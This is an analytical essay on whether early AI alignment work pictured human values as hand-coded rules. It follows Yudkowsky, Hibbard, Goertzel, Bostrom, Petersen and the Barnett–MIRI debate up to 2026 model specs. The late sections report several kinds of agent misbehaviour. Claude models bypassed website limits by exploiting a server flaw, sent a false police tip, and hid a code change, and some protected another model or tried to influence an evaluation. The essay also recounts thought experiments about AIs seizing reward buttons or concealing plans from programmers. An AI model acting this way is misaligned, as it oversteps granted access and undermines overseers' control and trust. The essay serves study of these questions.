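A critic can make a stronger argument from what Yudkowsky kept than from what he discarded, because in 2004 he still relied on programmers to do the specifying. But they would specify a way of finding out what people want, and he explained at some length why they should not specify the wants themselves. He gave the hypothetical example of human motivation as a sum of 245 separate drives. If programmers copied ten of them perfectly and left out the other 235, the AI would override those 235 for the sake of the ten. He added that most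 people who proposed great moral principles for AI were not even copying drives, but sentences that sound good to someone who already has the drives.

He also did not think that training would remove the danger. His two examples of a bad invariant both involve an AI that gets its goals from feedback. One values the pressing of a reward button, and the other fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

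Yudkowsky also restated his 2001 problem in standard terms in this essay, saying he had needed a correctable utility function that would stay correctable through self-modification. He said he had known the mathematics but not the names, so he had made up silly ones. He called his first theory "not even close" to right, though he could see the foundations of the new one in it. He insisted that he had never thought himself wise enough to lay down Ten Commandments for an AI. The 2001 text supports him on this last point, which is useful because people tend to remember their younger selves kindly.

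### How obsolete is obsolete?

Yudkowsky later told readers of his homepage to assume that a different person with the same name had written anything dated 2001 or earlier. The institute was less emphatic. It reissued *Creating Friendly AI* with no warning in the opening pages, which still include a request for comments on the current version. About ten years after publication, the institute's FAQ still linked to the document, which led a puzzled reader to start the LessWrong thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* to ask whether the document was worth reading.

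The replies are second-hand evidence, but they help show how people near the institute saw the document. One commenter accepted Yudkowsky's insistence that it was obsolete, but added that a few people at the institute thought it made important points found nowhere else. Another said that coherent extrapolated volition had largely superseded it. A third thought it fell short of the mathematical rigour the institute seemed to want. Several still recommended it, one because it was full of specific suggestions. Nobody in the thread objected that it proposed to hand-code human values.

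Readers also kept using the account in *Creating Friendly AI* of how things go wrong. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one person claimed that anyone clever enough to build an AI would be too clever to build a lethal one. Another replied with two examples from 2001, the Riemann hypothesis story and the conversations about love.

Yudkowsky was quick to call his own work obsolete. He said in the 2004 essay that it went out of date two days after he wrote it, because he had confused a starting procedure with a description of a pleasant future. He now thought his rules about how much agreement the AI needed before acting belonged mainly to the description. He added that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years was still current when he published it, and that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He used "obsolete" to mean that he had since thought of something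 better, not that he had come to believe the opposite.

### What a rejected design can still show

The abandonment of the design is a good argument against citing *Creating Friendly AI* as evidence that the alignment problem had a solution. Yudkowsky later decided that he had not understood the problem well enough to know whether he had solved it. The details of shapers and anchors also do not fairly represent his considered opinion after about 2003.

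The charge that early alignment work pictured values as coded rules, though, is a historical claim about what early writers thought, so it doesn't matter whether they were right. Yudkowsky told a correspondent that readers of *Creating Friendly AI* should now know how to build a Friendly AI, which shows he meant what he wrote. He had also held its central idea for two years by then, so it can't be a passing draft. If the document had consisted of moral rules for programmers to type in, critics would cite it despite his later change of mind, and they would be right to, so his defenders can cite it despite that change too.

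Yudkowsky's reasons for abandoning the design don't support the critics either. He complained of vagueness, of a standard of proof that was far too low, and of words like "realize" that hid an unsolved problem. A design can have all these faults whether its values are coded or taught. He kept the refusal to let programmers settle moral questions for everyone else. In 2004 he defended it by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda if its members were writing a superintelligence and honestly wanted not to ruin the future, and he thought he should follow that advice himself. Later writers kept it too. Nick Tarleton (2010), in a paper on the 2004 proposal, presents the proposal as an alternative to explicitly programming in any particular moral theory.

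Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness gives the critics some support. A programmer can leave "Friendliness" loosely described if the AI is going to work out the rest, but someone who demands a well-specified invariant has to worry about specifying it. That worry wasn't central to his account of the problem in 2001, but it was near the centre by 2004 and became more prominent in what he and his colleagues wrote from 2007 on. Critics mostly have these later works in mind, and a document from 2001 can't show what Yudkowsky and his colleagues assumed in them.

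## Whether one document speaks for the field

The charge that early alignment work pictured values as coded rules is about a field, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* may not have been typical of it. Bill Hibbard and Ben Goertzel published their own designs for the motives of very intelligent machines at about the same time, and both argued with Yudkowsky on mailing lists. In a quote at the front of Yudkowsky's document, Goertzel calls it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, but he later rejected its central structure.

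### What Hibbard and Goertzel wanted to fix in advance

Hibbard dismissed coded laws as firmly as Yudkowsky did. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for computer graphics researchers, he argued that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. He worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in the laws that governed it. He also compared such laws to expert systems, programs that try to reproduce intelligent behaviour with a fixed set of rules, and said that neither works. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he added that the laws would protect nobody if the machines judged their own cases, and that the cases would be too complex for people to judge.

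In his alternative, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into much more powerful machines as their innate emotions. The powerful machines would learn whatever behaviour made people happy, and would also learn to predict people's future happiness so that they could weigh immediate pleasure against a better life later.

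Hibbard saw some of the dangers in this. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. If two people have a happiness of 9 and a third has 3, the average is 7, and it rises to 9 when the third dies. He therefore took as his model a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention where they need it. He also wanted any values the machines held in their own interest to come only from wanting to serve people better.

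Hibbard's early proposal uses the word "hard-wire," but he wanted to hard-wire the product of training. In his plan, engineers freeze what a simpler machine has learned, so the value is fixed without anyone writing a definition of happiness.

Goertzel came closer to the idea of coding values in a May 2002 essay. He separated basic values, which nearly all people share, from the derived values that each culture builds on them. Nearly everyone values human life, for example, but people still disagree about abortion and capital punishment. He wanted programmers to build in the most abstract basic values and teach the AI the rest, because he expected abstract values to survive better when the AI rewrote itself.

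He then sorted his own basic values by how easy they would be to wire in. The easy ones included creating new patterns, keeping a diverse stock of them and staying healthy, all of which he thought a program could measure mathematically. Life and happiness were hard to wire in, because a young AI would have no concept of either.

Novamente, the AI system Goertzel was building, had a PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the brain's chemical pleasure signals. The system's simplest goal was to keep the PleasureNode satisfied, and its programmers had connected the easy values directly to it. For the hard ones, Goertzel planned to let human teachers raise the system's pleasure whenever it was with living things or happy people. He considered waiting until a mature AI had formed its own concept of human happiness and then connecting that concept to the PleasureNode. But the concept would be spread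 over many parts of the system, so programmers would have trouble finding it and might alter it when they made the connection. He also thought the AI would be fairly likely to undo the connection later.

Goertzel had already moved towards building in more goals after working with early prototypes. His team had to give them the goal of keeping themselves healthy, because a young system must treat using up all its memory as bad from the start, before it can work out that this would eventually be bad for other living beings. Yudkowsky had told programmers never to turn one of their own subgoals into a supergoal of the AI, but he had no running system to try this on.

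Of the designs that Goertzel, Hibbard and Yudkowsky proposed, Goertzel's relies most on hand-written goals. Even so, it only partly supports the claim that early alignment work pictured values as coded rules. The values he built in are about patterns and the system's own health, and he left the recognisably moral ones to teaching because he could see no way to write them. He also described Yudkowsky's proposal as "explicit morality training", and objected mainly to what Yudkowsky wanted to train the AI to value.

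### The quarrel over smiling faces

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI risk and asked people to replace any links to *Creating Friendly AI* with links to the chapter, which was the new standard introduction to the subject. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. He also discussed a story, possibly apocryphal, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without.

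Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do, and a molecular picture would not fool them. He added that he had replaced the frozen recogniser in 2004. In the newer version, one set of processes learns how to behave. Another keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises confirm or correct its judgments.

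Yudkowsky answered that the problem affects supervised learning in general, because any system trained on examples people have labelled ends up with some rule that fits most of those examples. A young AI can't make molecular faces, so nobody can label one "not a smile" during training. Once it can make them, the enormous number of tiny smiles would far outweigh the programmers' frantic frowns. Even a network the size of a galaxy could learn to recognise the weather instead of the tanks, because that answer is foolish only compared with what the programmers had in mind.

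Yudkowsky admitted that he had spent some years making the same mistake, judging how stupid an outcome was by how far it fell from what he wanted. He also told Hibbard that *Creating Friendly AI* was "a legitimate example of what not to do", though he would dislike seeing anyone use it that way.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between Hibbard's old plan and the new one. He didn't go into detail, but a plausible reason is that if the recogniser ever began to count the wrong things as people, it would then take corrections from those things. Hibbard's reply still has some merit, because continuing to learn would at least catch mistakes that appeared while real people were still in charge.

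Both men assumed that the machine would learn what to value. They disagreed about whether it would learn the right thing, and Yudkowsky's objection would make no sense if applied to a list of rules. This exchange is hard to reconcile with a history in which the field thought only of values that programmers code by hand.

### The burning building

People who make the charge more often have Yudkowsky's later essays in mind, especially *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which does describe someone entering a goal by hand. The essay imagines the Outcome Pump, a device containing a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If a coin landing heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1%, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

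The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't process English, so the user holds up her photograph, selects her whole body on the scanner and sets the pump to make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and pressing it almost always triggers a reset. As the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and crushes him.

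The user could have forbidden explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky says that each new clause records another of the user's judgements, until the wish becomes a giant table of the user's opinions on every possible course of events. He compares this to programming a chess computer by writing down a move for every possible position. He also lists judgements that would be hard to anticipate, such as whether to save the mother if the family dog would die as a result, or if a convicted murderer would die trying to rescue her.

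Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie is safe only if it judges outcomes by all the same standards as the person wishing, and then the person doesn't need to wish for anything in particular. So the hand-written goal in this essay is an example of failure, and Yudkowsky thinks that adding more clauses makes the attempt hopeless. He doesn't explain how a genie would come to share someone's standards. A reader who expects a proposal may supply the only method the story describes, which is to write them all down. (In 2024 he added a note saying that the essay concerns how much an AI would need inside it in order to want the right things.)

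His essay *Fake Utility Functions* ridicules people who think they have found an "Amazingly Simple Utility Function" that covers everything worth wanting. He argues that a superintelligence with every human value except those about running one's own life could produce something worse than death. His example is Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people so thoroughly that nobody can do anything for themselves anymore.

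*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) extends this argument. A mind with nearly all human values but no equivalent of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Another might seek the feeling of discovery or friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or had a friend. Yudkowsky writes that such minds contain "almost the whole specification of human value", which suggests a written list with an item missing. But in the same essay he says that a good future needs "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", where metamorals are the standards people use to improve their morals. "Inheritance" could mean learning or copying at least as easily as writing rules by hand. He argues that losing one part of human value would be disastrous, and this claim doesn't depend on how a mind acquires its values.

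### A function on paper and a function in a program

The term "utility function" causes much of the confusion. A utility function is a mathematical model of how a decision-maker ranks outcomes. Economists use one to describe a shopper without assuming that anyone programmed it into her. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky uses one to separate what a person wants from how she gets it, much as he had separated supergoals from subgoals in 2001. His example is a woman deciding whether to give her sick sister penicillin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sister's survival is worth 1 and her death 0, and that she has an 80% chance of surviving with the drug and a 30% chance without it. Giving her the drug then has an expected value of 0.8, and withholding it has an expected value of 0.3.

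Yudkowsky is describing a person, who has no line of code in her head for the sister's worth, but he sets out this model in a notation that looks like computer code. He even compares the two kinds of value to whole numbers and decimals in a programming language that does not convert one into the other. A reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that a programmer should type in the sister's worth.

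Hibbard's trained recogniser is also a utility function in the mathematical sense, because it scores each situation, even though nobody writes the formula. Warnings about a utility function that leaves something out therefore apply wherever the values come from, so Yudkowsky could use nearly the same argument against Hibbard's learned value as against the hand-written wish.

Some people did write as though programmers would type in the utility function. A post called *On the fragility of values* begins with the difficulty of "programming human values into an AI" and says that the values would be reasonably robust "once coded into a utility function". Its toy model has a hundred valuable things, including friendship, love and autonomy. A world's score is the lowest of its hundred ratings, so no amount of love can make up for a lack of friendship. If the programmers forget autonomy, a world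 rated 10 on everything else and 0 on autonomy scores 10 on their version and 0 on the correct one. The model is only a way of studying omissions, and nobody knows how to calculate a number for friendship, but the post does describe the job as coding.

Sympathetic readers sometimes took Yudkowsky's proposals the same way. A LessWrong summary of the philosopher David Chalmers' "The Singularity" says that "directly programming friendly values" into an AI smarter than humans might be feasible, and cites Yudkowsky's 2004 essay for the idea. The citation is misleading, because that essay proposes finding out what humanity would want. But since this misreading of the field's best-known proposal appeared on the field's own website, outsiders can hardly be blamed for sharing it.

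Yudkowsky gives his fullest and more careful definition of the idea behind these essays in *Complexity of value*, a reference page he last edited in 2016. He asks the reader to imagine writing an AI that will do the right thing "without further looking at humans". Because such an AI can't get more information from people, it would need to contain a large amount of information about what is good by the time its makers finish it. He uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake to argue that nobody could encode them all in one page of Python code.

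The technical measure here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce a given thing. A photograph of a forest has high Kolmogorov complexity, but the photographer doesn't have to type it in. Similarly, the claim that human values would take a great deal of code is about how much information they contain, and it leaves open whether programmers write that information or the AI collects it from people. Since the definition covers only an AI that has stopped observing people, it gives designers a good reason to build one that keeps observing them.

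### "Hopelessly out of reach"

By 2011 Yudkowsky was explicitly recommending that an AI learn human values. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), a short conference version of "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", he says that a wise strategy would use "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as the basis for the AI's further reflection. This is close to the 2001 plan, in which the AI starts from its programmers' morality and works towards something better, though the 2011 paper leaves out the mechanisms that supported that plan.

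Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these worries to a wide audience, is even clearer about the difficulty of coding values. The philosopher Petersen (2016) quotes the main passage in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Bostrom points out that no programming language has a built-in term for happiness. Somebody would have to define it, and then define the words in the definition, until only mathematical operations and the contents of memory were left. He thought writing out a complete set of human goals this way was "hopelessly out of reach". According to Petersen, all of Bostrom's suggestions for giving a superintelligence complex human values amount to having it learn them.

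Petersen argues that this applies to far simpler goals too. Suppose a company wants an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers must decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or would snap on first use. They must also decide whether paperclips still count once the AI has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more paperclips. If only useful paperclips count, the AI is much less dangerous. The programmers could show the AI a sample paperclip and ask for more like it, but then they would have to say which similarities matter. Petersen concludes that nobody can fully write out even a slightly abstract goal in advance, so an AI that has such a goal must have learned it.

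Petersen then raises a difficulty that also affects the 2001 design. Learning requires some standard of success. If an AI adjusts its final goal because that goal fails to meet a further standard, then the further standard was its final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. He calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't change what someone ultimately wants unless they appeal to something else she wants. Hibbard made much the same point in 2003, when he told Yudkowsky's defenders that values can only come from other values.

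Petersen answers that people often start with a goal too vague to act on and then learn what it involves. Even if Scrooge always wanted happiness, and found a better way to get it when he came to prefer good company to money, "happiness" gave him almost no guidance until he had worked out what it involved. Petersen thinks a mind can do this by looking for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and aims until they fit together and treating none of them as beyond revision. Yudkowsky's renormalization, in which the AI uses all of its philosophy to judge each part, works similarly.

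Petersen argues from this that a superintelligence is more likely to be ethical than Bostrom allowed, because coherence together with certain beliefs might lead it to act well. He accepts that coherence may not be enough, since a perfectly coherent Caligula could want to maximise suffering. Four years later, in *Machines learning values* (2020), he described the comfort he had offered Bostrom's readers as "pretty cold".

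Bostrom's favoured method gives the AI many candidate utility functions and a degree of confidence in each. Petersen writes it as a formula, which in plainer notation is

value of world *w* = sum over candidate functions *U* of P(*U* is the right one, given *w*) × *U*(*w*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is 70% confident in one function and 30% confident in another, whichever world it brings about. World A scores 10 on the first function and −100 on the second, while world B scores 5 on both. World A's expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 and world B's is 5, so the AI chooses B, although A scores higher on the function it considers more likely. Such an AI has reason to avoid anything that might be terrible while it is still learning what people value.

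To decide which function is right, the AI needs a further standard, which Bostrom calls a value criterion. His example is an instruction to realise whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. The AI may change its mind many times about what the envelope contains, but Bostrom says that this learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". Yudkowsky's AI of 2001 can similarly revise its beliefs about what Friendliness is while still aiming at it.

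The charge still has some force against the value criterion in 2014, because people have to write the criterion. Petersen complains that the method is wildly impractical to compute and shifts much of the problem to writing a criterion that people can control and an AI can apply. He also thinks the AI might be drawn towards worlds in which an easily satisfied function looked correct, which he calls "thinkful wishing".

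However, people would write only a pointer to the values. The sealed-envelope instruction mentions no values, and neither does Petersen's more practical example, "do what humans would find most rewarding", which an AI would interpret by watching what people do and listening to what they say about themselves. Researchers were calling this work value learning by then, and Petersen recommends a 2016 paper by Nate Soares of MIRI, *The Value Learning Problem*, as an overview. Turning the pointer into something a computer could follow was still a hard specification problem, but it was a different task from writing down what is good.

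## What language models change in the argument

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly, although nobody had coded the answers. Matthew Barnett thought this exposed a mistake in what MIRI had taught about alignment. He made his case that October in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. So many people misread it that he added a warning at the top that he was not saying MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand human values.

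### A function that people can consult

Barnett writes about value specification, by which he means obtaining an explicit function that rates outcomes about as accurately as an ordinary person would. This would be a usable version of F, the measure of a world's goodness that somebody had to supply in the 2001 design. An AI could understand human values without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie about an outcome or say nothing. Barnett therefore treats obtaining a function that people can consult as a separate achievement from building an AI that understands human values.

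He argued that MIRI's researchers thought it would be hard both to get this function and to get an AI to care about maximising it. He thought GPT-4 came close to supplying the function, and that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good and rely on the answer. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, but he concluded that one important part of alignment looked easier than MIRI had said and that its researchers should be more optimistic.

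Much of his evidence comes from a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, because Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Soares also distinguished specifying an AI's objective from making the AI pursue it, and said the critical work included designing a good way for the AI to learn values.

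Barnett's strongest quotation is from a page he assumes Yudkowsky wrote on the reference site Arbital. It describes the central problem as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. As of 2017, no formal proposal for this had survived criticism. That supports Barnett's thesis quite well, but the same passage distinguishes the problem from writing the values down by hand, so it is evidence against the charge that early alignment work pictured values as coded rules.

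Barnett's post doesn't really make that charge. He concludes that the complexity of human values mainly shows that an AI must learn them, which rules out only "extremely naive approaches". He came much closer to the charge a year later, when he restated his argument. In his opinion, AI safety theorists around 2015, particularly on LessWrong, commonly believed that a general AI would follow whatever goal its makers assigned, exactly and to the extreme. He says they often imagined the goal as a formal utility function, which programmers might hardcode in a language such as Python or C++. Barnett is recalling the community as it was fourteen years after *Creating Friendly AI*, and he gives no quotations.

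### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it prefers. He said that MIRI stressed the complexity of human wishes because all of that complexity has to get into the AI's preferences. He compared the usefulness of better predictions to that of smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, where bearing friction isn't the main obstacle. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen GPT-4, so he hadn't worded his older explanations to prevent this misreading.

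One defender of MIRI argued that training an AI to predict well should be easier than giving it good preferences. False beliefs cause mistakes that training can correct, but an AI that doesn't care about people can be just as good at astrophysics or economics, so getting better at those subjects won't make it kinder.

Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting, and he suspected that Yudkowsky had in mind a composite of other critics. The complaint was fair for much of Yudkowsky's reply. But the distinction between predictions and preferences matters to Barnett's thesis, because people can consult a function without the AI having the goal of maximising it.

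Soares found the argument hard to follow at first, but once he thought he understood it, he objected to what Barnett counted as specifying values. In his view, the hard part was finding something that would still be good after a superintelligence had pursued it as far as it could, rather than knowing what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought small flaws in a language model's picture of how people reason about morality could grow into large differences in the final result.

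Barnett asked Soares to name something in moral reasoning that people could do and models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on data up through 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition, the 2004 proposal to work out what humanity would want if it knew more. He conceded that this only loosely tested the ability they were discussing.

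Barnett also asked why the standard had to be higher than human judgement. Ordinary common sense would have saved the mother in Yudkowsky's burning building. Yudkowsky had also said he would rather enhance human intelligence than build an AI from scratch, although enhanced humans wouldn't have superhuman morals either. This is probably Barnett's best reply, but an enhanced human would presumably already care about people, and MIRI's researchers thought nobody knew how to make a machine care about them.

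Soares also said he usually began by telling people that values are fragile, because most of them immediately see describing goodness to a computer as an immense task. His best guess was that designers should avoid that task by pointing the AI at what people would find worth pursuing. A listener who heard only the first point could easily conclude that MIRI planned to write the description, which explains a good deal about the charge.

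Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, went through Barnett's quotations. In one fable from a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky describes an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. It asks its programmers, in good English, whether it may inject people with heroin. They add a penalty for giving people drugs, so it thinks of making people's brains produce their own opiates. By then it understands its programmers well enough to know they would object, so it hides the plan. Bensinger pointed out that this AI understands human wishes perfectly well. He asked what problem GPT-4 solved when an AI could already consult a person, and Barnett replied that there was considerably more value in having the function inside a computer.

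In 2023 Bensinger conceded that parts of an essay he wrote before joining MIRI seemed false or confusing, including the suggestion that anyone could give an AI a utility function they had written themselves. The essay had argued that nobody could simply instruct a young AI to become Friendly later, because the instruction "has to actually be coded in to the AI". Some of MIRI's staff liked the essay at the time. It is better evidence than anything in *Creating Friendly AI* for the charge that early alignment work pictured values as coded rules, though Bensinger says he wrote it soon after first learning about the subject.

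Soares defended himself by quoting the abstract of his paper *The Value Learning Problem*, where he writes that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act as intended. The abstract of an early version is closer to Barnett's reading. In it, Soares writes that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed" and worries about a poor fit between people's intentions and the formal specification. But even in that version, he proposes building a system that learns what to value.

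### How large is the target?

Another reader restated the dispute in terms of information, and Barnett accepted the summary of his side. If human values take a great deal of information to write down, an AI is very unlikely to end up with them by chance. For a target that takes N bits to describe, a random guess is right once in 2<sup>N</sup> tries, or about one in a million when N is 20. Barnett answers that a designer no longer needs to include all that information in the goal, because a short piece of code could tell the AI to ask a language model what is good.

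A critic replied that telling an AI to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others thought this comparison was unfair to language models, because a stranger on the phone would know little about the AI's situation and would think much more slowly than a superintelligence. A language model built into the AI could use everything the AI knew, at the same speed.

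One commenter raised a more serious difficulty, which is that as an AI understands the world better, every goal becomes easier to point to, including the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing human values once took 1,000 bits and describing "whatever gets a high rating" took 900. With a good language model, the two descriptions might shrink to 50 and 20 bits. If training favours simpler goals, so that each extra bit halves the odds, the wrong goal would still be 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, times likelier. Those odds are far better than the earlier 2<sup>100</sup> to one, but still nowhere near good enough. In practice, developers do more than wait for the simplest goal to appear, and nobody knows how to measure these lengths for a real model. But the calculation shows why an AI can understand human values very well and still acquire other goals.

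### The note on the burning building

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", his essay about the mother in the burning building, complaining that people were presenting the essay as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to misunderstand human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump in the story isn't an AI. The essay was about how much information human values contain, which mattered to his larger argument because an AI would have to want something equally complicated.

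Barnett replied that a clear and reliable function for rating outcomes would make this much easier, because the AI would only need to care about that one function, which people could connect to it directly. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function directly, because something physical has to carry it out. If a person carries it out by pressing a button, an AI that experiments will discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. The second AI in the 2001 conversations about love makes the same discovery about its programmer's satisfaction. Barnett was more hopeful that people could stay in control of the ratings, partly because checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one.

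Yudkowsky also restated the essay's point that trying to say what you want by imposing "crisp physical predicates on reality" won't work. On this reading, the essay warns against coding values by hand.

A later reviewer of Barnett's post found the note implausible, since the essay had always seemed to be a parable about AI. The reviewer, who reported having changed their mind, remembered the earlier view differently from both sides. In the reviewer's account, people in this circle already knew in 2007 that they couldn't hard-code human values, and they thought that by the time a superintelligence could extract those values, it would be too late. By 2023, the reviewer held, a language model could extract a rough version without killing anyone. This is the most convincing form of Barnett's thesis, because it concerns when a usable account of human values would become available and doesn't require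 anyone to have planned to code them.

### The 2001 design beside present models

Barnett doesn't cite *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky dated his view to 1996 without mentioning the document, Soares referred to his own paper on value learning, and Bensinger relied on papers and talks from 2011 onward. Citing it would have helped Yudkowsky, because in it he expected any dangerous AI to be able to learn what people value and thought the special problem was getting an AI to want to learn it.

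Comparing the 2001 design with present language models is therefore a matter of interpretation, and nobody in the dispute has endorsed the comparison that follows:

| | The 2001 design | Language models of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI gets its moral concepts | Lessons from its programmers and its own experience | Mostly text that people wrote for other purposes |
| Where people state the values | Sentences typed to the AI, with reasons | Public documents in plain English that guide training |
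| How the AI holds them | As beliefs that it and its programmers can examine | In a network of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret |
| What a correction does | Gives the AI evidence to weigh | Changes the numbers during training, or informs the model during a conversation |

Yudkowsky was largely right that understanding would come with intelligence, but wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language this well before it matched people at science. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought programmers might have to use a spelling mistake to teach an AI that people don't always type what they mean. A language model has usually learned this from ordinary text before anyone trains it to behave well. Much of his curriculum is therefore unnecessary, and programmers don't have to hand-code "harm" or "intention".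 His design had no working method for learning such concepts, but neural networks, which he had distrusted, later provided one.

### Values written in English

The 2001 design also assumed that an AI would hold its goals in a form people could read, but current models don't. Companies instead write down how they want a model to behave and train it to conform. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the company's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour and argues that the public needs a clear one.

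OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that models should work out what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value instead of just following instructions literally. OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Programmer affirmations had a similar role in the design in *Creating Friendly AI*.

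Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the document. A model helping someone compare job offers can take into account that the person once asked for predictable hours, but it should make that assumption visible so the person can correct it. It should also use judgement where it doesn't fully understand what someone wants. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to do much the same with gaps in its idea of Friendliness.

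OpenAI puts more of the moral content in writing than Yudkowsky did. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec's five values as principles and rules of action, and contrasts them with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. He notes that the revision left the firmest prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged. Developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within what the developers allow. The Model Spec permanently places OpenAI at the top of this order, whereas Yudkowsky intended a mature AI to give its programmers' morality no more weight than anyone else's.

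The objection to writing values down therefore applies better in 2026 than it did in 2001, but calling either company's document code would be misleading. In a classical AI program, "minimise harm" would be an empty label, the kind of suggestively named token that Yudkowsky warned about. A language model can use the phrase because it has learned from people's writing what they mean by harm.

The difficulty is getting a model to adopt the principles in the document. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and it is exploring training methods to help them learn its principles. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be as easy to look up as a thermostat's target temperature. People can read the Model Spec, but they have no equally reliable way to find out a trained model's goals. They have to infer those goals largely from the model's behavior and from imperfect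 tools for examining its network. They may therefore be unable to tell whether a model is uncertain about its goals or only behaves as though it were.

### Knowing the rule and working around it

Models sometimes act against rules they appear to understand. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company called most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude worked around restrictions when it could have stopped. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, discovered a security flaw there and ran commands on the server to finish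 its calculations.

This looks like a mild version of the broom and the cauldron, because the model kept pursuing its task after most of the people who assigned it would have wanted it to stop. Barnett predicted in 2023 that near-future AIs wouldn't fail dramatically at that sort of task, and he wasn't clearly wrong, since Anthropic judged the real-world harm to be minimal.

Other cases in the same report are weaker evidence of a gap between knowing and wanting. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another case, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms, and Anthropic thought the model was making up example content with no intention to deceive. These are mistakes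 of understanding or attention, and an AI that cared a great deal about its instructions could make them too.

Anthropic found that training was part of the problem. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for getting around the limits of their tools. In 2001 Yudkowsky had warned that goals adjusted by a signal could become mere proxies for that signal. A model that learned to get around obstacles because this raised its score is a small, practical example, regardless of what its written principles say about following rules. Anthropic also said that alignment training might not be enough and that models would need restricted access and continuous monitoring.

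In separate case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models that acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions. Some protected another model or tried to influence an evaluation, and one agent hid a code change. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on its earlier tests, in which models had resorted to blackmail. Training can evidently change a model's inclinations, which is encouraging for Barnett's side. But those inclinations don't follow automatically from the model's understanding, as Yudkowsky maintained in both 2001 and 2023.

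Some readers of Barnett's post doubted that predicting a wish and fulfilling it are so clearly separate in a language model. If a model predicts that a helpful assistant would give a certain answer, it produces that answer, so in a sense it has fulfilled the user's wish by predicting it. This argument works well for a single reply but is less reassuring for an agent that takes many steps and finds a way around each obstacle, because the agent can describe the proper limit correctly and still go past it.

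### Strange drives and safe behaviour

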